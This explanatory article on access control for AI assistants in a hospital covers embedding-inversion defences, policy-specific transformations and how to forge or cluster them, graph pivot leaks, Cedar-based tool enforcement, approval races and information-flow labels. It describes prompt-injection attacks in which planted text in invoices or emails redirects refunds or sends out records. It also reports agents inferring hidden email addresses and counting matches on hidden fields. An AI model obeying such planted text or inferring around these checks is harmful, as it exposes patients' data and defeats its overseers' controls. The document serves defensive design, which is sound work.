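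Multiplying every embedding by a secret number c does not protect the embeddings. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can cancel c by rescaling each vector to length 1. Shuffling the patch vectors of a page can also be reversed. It cut the words that Liu and colleagues recovered to about 8%, but each vector still held clues to its position. A model that restored the order raised the share of pages that the search could identify from 3.8% to 93.5%. Liu and colleagues had no comparable way to undo another defence, which merges vectors from different parts of the page.

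Feng and colleagues propose storing embeddings of questions in place of embeddings of the passages. For each passage, a language model writes several questions that the passage could answer. The database stores the questions' embeddings in random order, and a separate table links them to the passages. An attacker's reconstructions scored 0.27 on average for single-word overlap with the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Search quality stayed close to that of an ordinary index. But the hospital would have to run a language model over every passage and store several vectors for each, and a generated question can contain a patient's name and illness.

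None of these defences is strong enough to justify protecting the vectors less than the documents. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules suited to the source text. For the hospital, this means deleting a letter's vectors along with the letter, and preventing engineers who may not read letters from copying the index to a test machine. Many vector databases also store each passage's text beside its embedding, so a thief can read the text without inverting the embedding.

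### A secret transformation for each policy

Some researchers have tried to both hide embeddings from the company that stores them and enforce permissions, using an approach called geometric access control. A trusted server at the hospital has a secret transformation for each policy, such as "clerks" or "physicians only". It transforms each embedding before sending it to the outside database, and does the same to each question. The transformation preserves distances between embeddings under the same policy but moves embeddings under different policies apart, so the passages nearest to a clerk's question should all be passages for clerks.

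Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, give a general form for these transformations. Leaving out the noise and distortion that some versions add, an embedding e under policy p becomes:

uₚ(e) = [Rₚe ; Maₚ]

The first part, Rₚe, is the embedding after a rotation (or a similar change that preserves lengths and angles). The second part is an anchor, a fixed direction aₚ that every passage under the policy shares, weighted by M. The semicolon means that the server joins the two parts end to end into one longer vector. Embeddings and anchors have length 1, and the anchors of different policies are perpendicular.

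How large must M be to put every permitted passage ahead of every forbidden one? Take a question with embedding q under policy p. Its dot product with a passage under the same policy is:

uₚ(q) · uₚ(e) = Rₚq · Rₚe + M²(aₚ · aₚ) = q · e + M²

The rotation cancels out because both sides have undergone it. For a passage under another policy, r, the anchors are perpendicular and their product is zero:

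uₚ(q) · uᵣ(e) = Rₚq · Rᵣe

Every transformed vector has squared length 1 + M². Dividing by this gives the cosine similarities:

same policy: (q · e + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policy: (Rₚq · Rᵣe) / (1 + M²)

A dot product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. The least relevant permitted passage therefore scores at least (M² − 1) / (1 + M²), and the most similar forbidden passage scores at most 1 / (1 + M²). The permitted passage always ranks higher if M² − 1 > 1, which means:

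M² > 2

With M = 1.5, for example, every permitted passage scores at least 0.38 and every forbidden one at most 0.31.

This guarantee is about ranking, so the search will return forbidden passages if the software requests more passages than the policy covers. If a policy covers six passages and the search returns ten, the other four are forbidden. A minimum score between the two limits would remove them. M can also be too large. Differences in relevance shrink by a factor of 1 + M², and with M at one billion they became too small for the computer to represent. The search then found only 2% of the relevant passages, although it still returned nothing forbidden.

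Nouyep and colleagues tested three published transformations and a combination of two of them on 3,600 medical documents, divided equally among nine policies. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86% of all returned passages were forbidden. With any of the transformations, both figures were zero. The transformed index also found as many relevant permitted passages as a plain filter that removed forbidden documents before the search. The transformations therefore enforced permissions as well as a filter but no better, so any advantage over a filter would have to come from secrecy.

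### What an attacker can learn from transformed vectors

The transformations provided much less secrecy than isolation. Nouyep and colleagues tested three attacks.

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the original embeddings | 200 to 400 known pairs | At least 80% of the correct top ten search results |
| Forge a question under a forbidden policy | 200 to 1,800 known pairs and direct access to the database | At least 80% of the correct top ten search results |
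| Find out which passages share a policy | Only the stored vectors | Nearly perfect grouping |

A known pair consists of an original embedding eᵢ and its transformed version vᵢ. With enough pairs, an attacker can estimate the transformation by least squares, choosing the matrix W that minimises:

Σ ‖Weᵢ − vᵢ‖²

Applying W to a new question produces a forgery, and fitting the matrix in the opposite direction recovers original embeddings. For embeddings of 384 numbers, 300 pairs were enough, even though each pair fixes the effect of W in only one direction. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions than that, which helps explain the result. In the smallest model tested, 159 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. This also helps explain why recovery was hardly more difficult with embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

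Forgery required more pairs when each policy had its own secret rotation, from 500 with the smallest embeddings to as many as 1,800 with the largest. One method used the same rotation for all policies and changed only the anchor. An attacker could learn that rotation from 200 to 300 pairs under their own policy and then needed only one pair from the forbidden policy.

These two attacks assume a strong attacker, a registered user who conspires with the database company to get pairs from a policy they are not allowed to read. To forge a question, the user must also be able to send a transformed vector to the database without going through the hospital's server, which few hospital clerks could do. The threat is more realistic if the attacker already knows some of the documents. For example, the hospital's corpus includes published guidelines, and anyone can compute their original embeddings,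 though the attacker would still have to work out which stored vectors belong to the guidelines.

The grouping attack needs no such help, because the database company can run a standard clustering program on the vectors it stores. The resulting groups scored 0.97 to 1.00 for agreement with the true policies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Groups made from untransformed embeddings scored about 0. The company would not learn what each policy is called, but it could see how many passages each one covers and which passages belong together. The groups are visible because the transformation separates passages with different policies, which is also how it keeps clerks away from physicians' letters.

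Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server authenticate every transformed question, which would block forgeries, and that it change the secret transformations periodically so that old pairs become useless. They did not test either measure, and neither would hide the groups. Where the vectors must stay secret, they suggest cryptographic search instead.

### Searching encrypted vectors

With full encryption, the database company stores vectors it can't read, which makes it hard to find the ones nearest to a question. The hospital could use a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Comparing one question with 10,000 embeddings of 1,536 numbers each takes about 15 million multiplications. A computer does these almost instantly on unencrypted numbers, but each operation is far slower on encrypted ones.

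A graph index such as HNSW would avoid most of the comparisons, but the path through the graph depends on the question. A company that sees which encrypted records each search reads can learn something about the questions and the passages. Nouyep and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered data from these access patterns. Hiding the patterns requires reading extra records or repeatedly moving records, which adds traffic and delay.

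Encryption that preserves distances takes much less computation because the database can search the encrypted vectors with ordinary software. Nouyep and colleagues attacked three methods, including one of this type, which was about as easy to learn from known pairs as the others. The distance information that the database uses for search also makes the transformation learnable.

The hospital has a simpler option. Its whole index takes 61 megabytes, so the outside company can store an encrypted copy while the hospital's own server decrypts it and searches it in memory. An organisation with ten million passages would need about 61 gigabytes of memory, which is possible but harder. In either case, encryption only keeps the text from the storage company. The hospital's server must still apply the permissions that distinguish a clerk from a physician.

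### From a permitted passage to a forbidden one

Two stores that are each safe on their own can still leak data when software combines them. Some assistants add a knowledge graph to the vector index. The graph is a network of the people, organisations and things that the documents mention, and it helps with questions that no single passage answers. The software first finds the passages most similar to the question, then looks up the entities they mention and follows the graph to other passages that mention them.

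Suppose a clerk asks about an invoice for a scan. The vector search respects the clerk's permissions and returns the invoice, which names the radiologist. The graph connects the radiologist to every letter that mentions them, and the software adds some of those letters to the context. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, compares this to the confused deputy problem. The program that follows the graph can read all of it but acts for a clerk who can't.

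Thornton measured how often the context contained at least one passage that the user was not allowed to see.

| Collection | Vector search only | With the graph | With the graph and a permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents, 4 tenants | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Enron emails, 5 departments | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
| US company filings, 4 industries | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

These were ordinary questions, with no planted documents. In the invented collection, the average query retrieved about 110 items, 16 of which were forbidden passages. Leakage rose with the number of entities that tenants shared, such as suppliers and staff. But removing all the deliberately shared entities barely changed the proportion of queries that leaked, because the software also treated dates and sums of money as entities. A hospital therefore couldn't fix the problem by deleting a few well-known names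 from the graph.

Every leak took two steps, from a permitted passage to an entity and from that entity to a forbidden passage, because the graphs Thornton built mainly linked passages to entities. A graph with more links between entities could also leak over longer paths. Limiting the search to one step would stop the leak but would also defeat the purpose of the graph, since the search could not get from one passage to another.

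The fix was to check the tenant and sensitivity label of every item the graph search returned before any of it reached the model. This eliminated the measured leakage in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It also blocked four attacks in which someone planted documents to create links to forbidden text, because the check uses the labels of the passage at the end of a path, regardless of the path itself. The check relies on correct labels, so people who upload documents should not be able to choose them.

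The check halved the context in the invented collection, from about 110 items to 56, but some of what it removed was harmless. It dropped everything without the user's tenant label, including entities, which had no label because the same supplier can appear in several tenants' documents. Thornton suggests labelling each entity with all the tenants whose documents mention it, and letting the software pass through an entity if the user's tenant is among them, but this has not been tested.

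Such labels may still be too coarse. Thornton's system gives the model an entity's name, type and three main relations. A clerk might be allowed to read an invoice that mentions the radiologist, but the relation "is treating" between the radiologist and a particular patient might come from a letter that clerks can't read. Thornton did not count entities as leaks, so the measurements would not have included this kind of leak. Each relation needs the permissions of the document it came from.

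### Permissions for summaries of several documents

Summaries have the same problem as relations, but to a greater degree. The hospital may have a model write a monthly overview of each department from its letters, contracts and invoices, then add the overviews to the corpus. If the software labels each overview according to the folder where it is saved, clerks may be able to read the content of letters they can't open. Filtering the letters won't prevent this, because the content is now in another document.

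The safe default is that someone may read a summary only if they may read everything that went into it. For a summary s of documents d:

readers(s) = ⋂ readers(d), taken over every document d that the model read to write s

The rule has to include every document the model read, even those it doesn't seem to have used, because any part of the input can influence the output. The same rule applies to embeddings, generated questions, facts in a knowledge graph and answers saved for later users.

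This default can be very restrictive. If clerks may read 90% of the documents that go into overviews, and each overview draws on 20 of them chosen at random, clerks may read only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the overviews. The hospital could instead write a separate overview for each role from the documents it may read. With two roles, this doubles the model calls, which is affordable. An organisation with 80 roles would probably do this only for the most useful overviews.

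Some summaries of confidential records are harmless. The billing department may need the number of scans in March, for example, and that number identifies nobody. The hospital can allow such exceptions, provided that a person with authority over the records approves each type of summary. A model should not make that decision, for the same reasons it should not decide who may read the original letters.

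The software also has to record which documents went into each summary. If a physician later restricts or deletes one of the letters, the hospital can find the summaries that used it and rewrite them. Without that record, the letter's contents remain in the existing summaries.

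## Checking each tool call and its result

Permission checks on passages control what the assistant can find, but not what it does with its other tools. A token's scopes control that only roughly, because they don't limit the amount or the invoice in a call. To control individual calls, the hospital can put an enforcement point between the agent and its tools. This is a program that every call and every result passes through.

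### The path of a call

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a design of this kind called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. The checks run in separate software, so the model can't change the rules or choose which ones apply. At the hospital, a call would go through these steps:

1. The platform attaches the identities of the user and the agent. It takes both from the signed-in session and never from the call's arguments, because the model writes the arguments and planted text can influence them. If the refund tool had an argument called `role`, an attacker would only have to get the model to write "supervisor" there.
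2. A connector translates the call into terms that a policy can use: an action, a resource and the fields involved. A request to change row 4471 of a billing table becomes "refund invoice 4471". If the connector has no translation for a call, the enforcement point refuses it.
3. A policy engine allows, refuses or holds the call. It refuses every call that no rule allows, a principle called default deny.
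4. The enforcement point narrows an allowed request. It can add a condition to a query, lower the number of records or remove fields from an update.
5. It sends the narrowed request to the tool with a credential that the agent never sees.
6. When the result comes back, it removes records the user may not see, then removes fields from the remaining records, and then masks sensitive patterns in the text, such as card numbers. Only the remainder enters the model's context.

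If the clerk asks for a patient's invoices, the enforcement point might limit the query to 100 invoices, drop those from the psychiatric ward and delete the field with the clinical reason for each scan. It has to drop records before it deletes fields, because it needs the ward field to identify the psychiatric invoices, even if the clerk isn't allowed to see that field.

The last step requires a description of what each tool returns. MCP servers have been able to declare this since mid-2025, but Millstone and colleagues cite a count that found such descriptions for only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers. For the other tools, somebody has to write the description and keep it up to date. No rule can cover a field that the description leaves out.

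### Why hiding a tool is not enough

A simpler measure is to remove forbidden tools from the list that the model sees. Uppala's tests showed that a model then stops choosing them, so this is worth doing. But the list affects only what the model is likely to request. A model that reads a hidden tool's name in a document can still use the tool if the software that runs the calls accepts that name. That software therefore has to check each call. The check also has to cover every route to the tool, which is one reason to sandbox agents that can run their own code.

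Hiding tools doesn't protect the ones that the task requires. A clerk's assistant needs the refund tool, and an attacker can plant text in an invoice that changes which account receives the money without changing which tool the assistant calls. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*. In one of their tests, on Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against their full system. When they removed its check on sensitive arguments but kept its controls on tools and kinds of effect, 24.0% succeeded.

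### A policy for refunds

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules in a form that software can analyse. A policy for the refund tool might look like this, with Millstone and colleagues' notation for holding a call:

```
@id("small_refund")
permit (principal in Role::"billing_clerk",
        action == Action::"refund",
        resource is Invoice)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

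@id("large_refund")
@transform("defer")
@approver("billing_supervisor")
@defer_timeout("3600")
permit (principal in Role::"billing_clerk",
        action == Action::"refund",
        resource is Invoice)
when { context.amount > 200 };

@id("over_refund")
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"refund",
        resource is Invoice)
when { context.amount > resource.refundable };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. The lines that begin with `@` are annotations, which don't affect Cedar's decision. The enforcement point reads them afterwards and holds the call if an annotation requires it.

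Suppose a patient paid $240 on invoice 4471, for two scans at $120 each, and has had no refund yet.

- The assistant requests a refund of $120. `small_refund` matches and nothing forbids the call, so the billing system receives it.
- The assistant requests $240. `large_refund` matches, so the enforcement point stores the call and sends nothing to the billing system. The assistant learns only that the call is pending. If a supervisor approves it within 3,600 seconds, that exact call goes ahead. Otherwise it expires and counts as refused.
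- The assistant requests $2,400. `large_refund` matches again, but `over_refund` forbids the call. The assistant receives a plain failure message that doesn't reveal the rule.

No rule mentions physicians, but a refund requested by a physician also fails because no `permit` rule matches it. The policy would still allow a $120 refund on another patient's invoice, because its rules cover the clerk's job and not the current task.

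### A ceiling set by the data's owner

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement combines two policies. The owner of the data, here the billing department, writes one that applies to every agent using the billing system. The team that runs the assistant can add a second policy for its own agent, but this policy can only remove permissions.

Suppose the owner's policy allows a query q that returns up to n invoices with a set of fields F. The assistant's policy adds a condition t, a limit of 100 invoices and its own set of fields, G. The enforcement point then applies:

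query: q ∧ t

number of records: min(n, 100)

fields: F ∩ G

None of these operations can permit more than the owner's policy alone, and the order of the restrictions doesn't matter. Each extra role, by contrast, can only add permissions. The assistant's team can edit its policy without asking the billing department, because at worst the assistant will be able to do too little, or everything the owner's policy allows. This arrangement does not correct an owner's policy that is too generous.

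### Results from 3,621 trials

Millstone and colleagues tested the design on 71 tasks with imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work requests. They ran 3,621 trials with different combinations of model and protection. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Every trial in this comparison included six data-handling rules in the prompt, and half also added the enforcement point. A trial failed if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

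| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules and enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task fulfilled safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt mostly affected what the models revealed in their answers. The share of answers containing an exact protected value was 27.5% without the rules and 3.7% with them, but protected data entered the context in about half of the trials either way.

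The enforcement point reduced the share of fulfilled tasks mainly because it was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the grading still counted the forbidden requests as work to complete. The agents fulfilled none of these 12. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the enforcement point had to narrow something and 90.0% of the five it left alone, or 60.9% of all 71 tasks.

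Most of the work the enforcement point prevented was unsafe. When the rules were only in the prompt, the agents completed 79.1% of tasks but only 22.0% safely, so little more than a quarter of the completed work was safe. With the enforcement point, nearly all of it was. In the table, safe completion rose by 36.9 percentage points, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). This estimate weights each group of related tasks equally, so that groups with many variants don't dominate. With this weighting, failures fell by 41.2 points rather than 57.4.

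These figures don't predict results on an ordinary working day. The researchers chose tasks in which the policy usually had to act, and five unaffected tasks are too few to show how often it blocks legitimate work. They prepared both the tasks and the policies, and they work for Redpanda, which sells a product of this kind. The reduction in failures is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but a hospital's first policy would probably fit its tasks less well.

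Much of the protection came from editing the results of tool calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46.7% of trials were free of failures when the controls covered only calls, queries and whole records. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking other fields and restricting updates raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in free text raised it to 100%. A hospital that only allowed or refused calls would miss most of this benefit.

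When a model that reviewed the agent's messages replaced the enforcement point, 58.6% of trials still failed, because the reviewer saw the text only after the data had entered the context and the changes had gone through. The reviewer also required 930 additional model calls.

### Guessed addresses and counted rows

The enforcement point didn't stop the models from inferring withheld information. In four of the 1,065 trials with full protection, the answer contained a person's exact email address, which had never entered the context. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format.

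In another trial, the agent searched on an email field it wasn't allowed to see and reported how many records matched. It found two matches for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". The enforcement point masked the addresses in the results, but the system behind it still used them to evaluate the query. At the hospital, a clerk could ask how many invoices have a certain patient's name and the diagnosis "HIV". A count of one would reveal the diagnosis even if that field were removed from the results.

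The hospital can't ban all conditions on hidden fields, because its own policy may need them, as with the psychiatric ward. The software has to distinguish the conditions the policy adds from those the agent writes. Millstone and colleagues also suggest rounding counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting series of related queries, but they tested none of these.

### Permissions for a single task

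Three other systems check the arguments of each call and try to limit the agent to what the current task needs. All three have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model read the user's request and write a list of permitted tools and arguments. Progent blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list, P′, to replace the current one, P. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then checks whether:

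A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Here A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. If the condition holds, the new list only removes permissions, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. For the clerk's request, the first list might allow only a search for the patient's invoices. Adding permission to refund invoice 4471 would need approval, but restricting emails to the patient's address would not. If planted text caused the model to add an attacker's address, the solver would detect the expansion.

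AgentCap (Suresh and Gao, 2026) relies on policies that developers write in advance for each application. When a call satisfies the policy, AgentCap issues a signed token for it. The token specifies the agent, action, resource, session, stated purpose, expiry time and number of uses, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once, whereas an OAuth token usually covers many calls. AgentCap also refuses a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, if the value comes only from untrusted text. Each step took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

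In ToolFence, a model given only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a list of permissions before the agent reads any outside text. Each permission specifies a tool, a number of uses and, for each sensitive argument, either an exact value or the source it must come from. For example, a refund amount might have to come from the invoice that the billing search returned. Ordinary software checks every call against the list. If the list lacks a permission for a call, another model reviews the call and can add the permission.

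| System | Who writes the task's permissions | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request | 39.9% → 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Little change |
| AgentCap | Developers, for each application | 45.6% → 5.1% (GPT-4o); 33.2% → 0% (GPT-5.4) | Down 3.1 and 7.2 points |
| ToolFence | A model, before it sees outside text | 21.2% → 0% (Qwen3-max) | Down 2.0 points |

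The rows come from tests with different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But Suresh and Gao tested Progent under the same conditions as AgentCap. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent, because Progent's generated policies often allowed only the values its model had predicted.

This problem gets much worse when the request doesn't determine the steps. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) tested Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must learn what to do next from outside text. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks without protection but only 21.7% with Progent. On AgentDojo, the same model's score fell only from 87.8% to 81.6%. Both groups that re-tested Progent were promoting their own systems, but their findings are consistent.

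ToolFence handles unexpected steps by adding permissions during the task. On another benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with this feature. Without it, the model completed 35.8%, fewer than with no protection. But an attacker can mislead the model that reviews new permissions. The AgentLAB benchmark spreads its attacks over many records, so that the harmful action looks like a natural part of the work. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%. According to Li and colleagues, the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

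An agent that can never gain permissions will fail at many legitimate tasks, but if it can gain them, someone has to judge requests that may come from an attacker. Progent's results suggest that people could make some of these decisions. Only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed these updates and the initial policies, no attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when the software approved everything.

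### Who writes the policy

The billing department knows its own rules but probably doesn't write rules in Cedar. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate written rules into Cedar. Their example was an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of those rules by hand. One model drafted the Cedar rules, and Cedar's tools checked the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never have an effect. Another model then judged whether the draft matched the original text. The process repeated until the draft was good enough.

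Mondl and colleagues applied the new policy to recorded runs of the agent, and it blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs that tried to change a record. They see this as evidence that it covers more of the 88 rules than the hand-written policy. But these runs involved no attacks, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. The two rules that blocked calls most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. A live agent might have learned to do both after being blocked, which was impossible in a recorded run. The high block rate is therefore consistent with a thorough policy, but also with one that makes the assistant useless for anything but reading.

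ActGov provides a better test because Zhang and colleagues also measured completed tasks. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and known attacks. A solver then searches for any case in which the draft would violate a fixed security requirement. If the solver finds one, the model revises the draft. Administrators review the final version, which doesn't change while the agent is running. With each of four models, at most 0.7% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded, and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 60.0% of ordinary tasks. When the researchers used a policy drafted for AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded but completion fell to 10.0%. A hospital should therefore expect to develop a policy from its own tasks rather than copy another organisation's.

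In these tests, the policies' main fault was blocking too much. That is safer than blocking too little, but Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may respond by turning the protection off.

Automatic analysis can find some mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. If an administrator added a rule forbidding all refunds above $200, Cedar's analysis tools could show that `large_refund` would never take effect. AgentCap's analyser found a similar fault in a customer-service policy, where one rule required a permission that another excluded, so no agent could delete a customer.

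These tools analyse the rules but can't check whether they match what the organisation wants. Cedar's tools also ignore the annotations that make the enforcement point hold a call. If somebody deleted `@transform("defer")` from `large_refund`, Cedar would still allow the same requests, but large refunds would no longer wait for a supervisor. To catch this, the hospital also needs tests with sample calls, such as one checking that a $240 refund is held.

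A model can safely do much of the policy writing if its mistakes can only restrict the agent further. The billing department would approve the owner's policy, perhaps from a model's draft, and a model could then narrow it for each task. As with Noyan's fixed ceiling for each role, a mistake in the narrowing couldn't let the agent do more than the department approved.

### Between approval and execution

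When a call is held for approval, the invoice can change between the supervisor's approval and the refund. Suppose the supervisor approves the $240 refund at ten o'clock, when the invoice has no earlier refunds. At five past, another clerk refunds one of the two scans by hand. If the assistant's refund goes through at ten past, the hospital will have paid back $360 on a $240 invoice.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults in how the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code handled approvals. The vendors have fixed all of these faults. In five advisories, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it even though somebody had since rewritten the file. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running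 a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common such faults are across products.

LangChain, a software toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves a call. When the agent resumes, LangChain runs the call without checking whether the approval is still valid. In 23 test runs, Santos-Grueiro arranged for the relevant facts to change before execution. LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes, but the software refused them all when a check was added at the moment of execution.

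Santos-Grueiro calls this check commit-time authorization. The system that makes the change must confirm that a current approval covers this exact call and that the facts behind the approval still hold. The check and the change must be one indivisible operation, because otherwise the facts could change between the check and the refund.

All the evidence also has to belong to a single approval. If J stands for an approval together with the facts it depends on, the requirement is:

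there is a J for which every condition holds

A weaker check requires only that each condition hold for some J, not necessarily the same one. Suppose one supervisor approved the refund before somebody corrected the invoice, and another approved it after the correction but then withdrew. The weaker check would allow the refund because the first supervisor's approval is still in force and the second supervisor's record has the current version of the invoice, even though nobody has a standing approval for that version.

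Telling the model about changes helps but can't replace the check. When an approval or related fact changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. In the LangChain tests, however, the model had no turn between the change and the execution, so no notice could have reached it in time.

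Selecting and checking the evidence added less than a millisecond on average to an approval process that took about 50 milliseconds in total. The check causes more refusals when several workers try to change the same record. When 16 workers tried at the same time, the first change updated the record's version, and the other 15 attempts failed because their approvals were for the old version.

If separate systems store approvals and invoices, the approval system can issue a single-use reservation for the exact refund, which the billing system uses up when it makes the payment. Once the approval system has issued the reservation, a supervisor can't cancel it by withdrawing approval, so it should expire quickly.

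### Standing approvals and approval fatigue

Many agent products let users choose "always allow" instead of approving each call. According to Santos-Grueiro, such a rule can be sound if software uses it to authorise each exact call separately, and if the recorded scope covers everything that goes into the operation. "Always allow refunds of up to $50 on the invoice that the clerk has open" could meet this standard. "Always allow the refund tool" is too broad because it doesn't limit the amount or the recipient. A rule that always allows a script is also too broad if somebody else can edit it.

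A well-written standing rule is part of the policy, so the hospital's billing department should approve it, and it should expire or come up for review. If each clerk can create such rules by clicking a button, the clerks' choices will gradually replace the department's policy.

Without standing rules, people have to approve more calls than they can properly examine. If the hospital issues 400 refunds a day and a supervisor needs a minute for each, reviewing them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If only 5% are above $200, holding just those, as this section's policy does, would take 20 minutes. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises, since tired approvers may start to accept everything.

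The approval screen also has to show the call that will run. For a refund, this means the invoice, amount and receiving account from the stored call. A summary written by the assistant would be easier to read, but planted text that caused a bad refund could also make the summary look harmless.

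## Restricting actions according to what has been read

Rules that check one call at a time can miss a leak that takes two permitted calls. Suppose Dr Osei, a physician at the hospital, asks the assistant to compare an email from a patient's family doctor with the patient's record. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the record to the email's sender. Physicians may read records and send email, so the role allows both calls. Limiting recipients would not help much, because physicians have good reasons to write to outside doctors, patients and insurers. To tell a leak from an ordinary reply, the software has to track what the assistant read before it tried to send anything.

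### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image an attacker may have written
- a way to communicate with the outside

The third covers loading a web page or an image as well as sending email, because loading either one sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can contain stolen text.

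Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers never to give one agent all three capabilities. This is difficult because a single tool can provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the security vendor Noma studied popular MCP servers and found that half of those able to communicate externally also had the other two capabilities.

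The hospital's physicians need all three, so removing any of them would hinder their work. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, considers outside communication the easiest to remove, for example by blocking network destinations. OpenAI did something similar in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode, and OpenAI's head of security says the mode isn't meant for everyone.

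The advice may still be warranted for some newer products that resist planted text well. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in its coding tool. But that result can't rule out a low success rate, and someone who sends planted emails in bulk can make far more than 720 attempts. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

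### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control restricts an agent's actions according to what it has read, whereas a ban on the combination applies regardless of what the agent does with its tools. Software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything derived from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted, because an attacker may have written the data). Confidentiality is the set of people allowed to read the data.

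When software combines data labelled (i₁, R₁) with data labelled (i₂, R₂), the result gets the label:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes U is U. As with the hospital's monthly summaries, everything in the context counts as a source, and only someone who may read every source may read the result. Whatever the model writes therefore gets the context's label.

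Before a tool call, the software applies one or both of two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the context that produced the call must have integrity T.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient must be among the readers of the data being sent.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the first rule to consequential actions, such as a refund. A tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of the two rules. If the context is fully trusted, no attacker can have prompted the disclosure, so the user probably intended it.

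Dr Osei's request starts with the label (T, everyone). The patient record is (T, physicians). The email is (U, {sender, Osei}), because Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers. After the assistant has read both, the context's label is:

(T ⊔ T ⊔ U, everyone ∩ physicians ∩ {sender, Osei}) = (U, {Osei})

The table shows which calls remain possible at each stage.

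| Call | Record only: (T, physicians) | Email only: (U, {sender, Osei}) | Both: (U, {Osei}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open another record | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Email Dr Osei | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Email another physician | allowed | refused | refused |
| Email the outside sender | allowed | allowed | refused |

The last row is a small example of the trifecta. The assistant may write to the outside doctor after reading either text but not after reading both, in either order. The third row is stricter than the hospital would want, since the other physician may open the record anyway. Labelling incoming medical mail as readable by all physicians would fix that. The rules are also strict for clerks, because a refund requires a trusted context and a single outside email in the context blocks every refund.

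As the first column shows, the assistant may email the record to anyone when its context contains only the record, so the labels won't prevent it from choosing the wrong address by mistake. The hospital could require every email to satisfy both rules, but physicians could then never use the assistant to send a record to an outside doctor.

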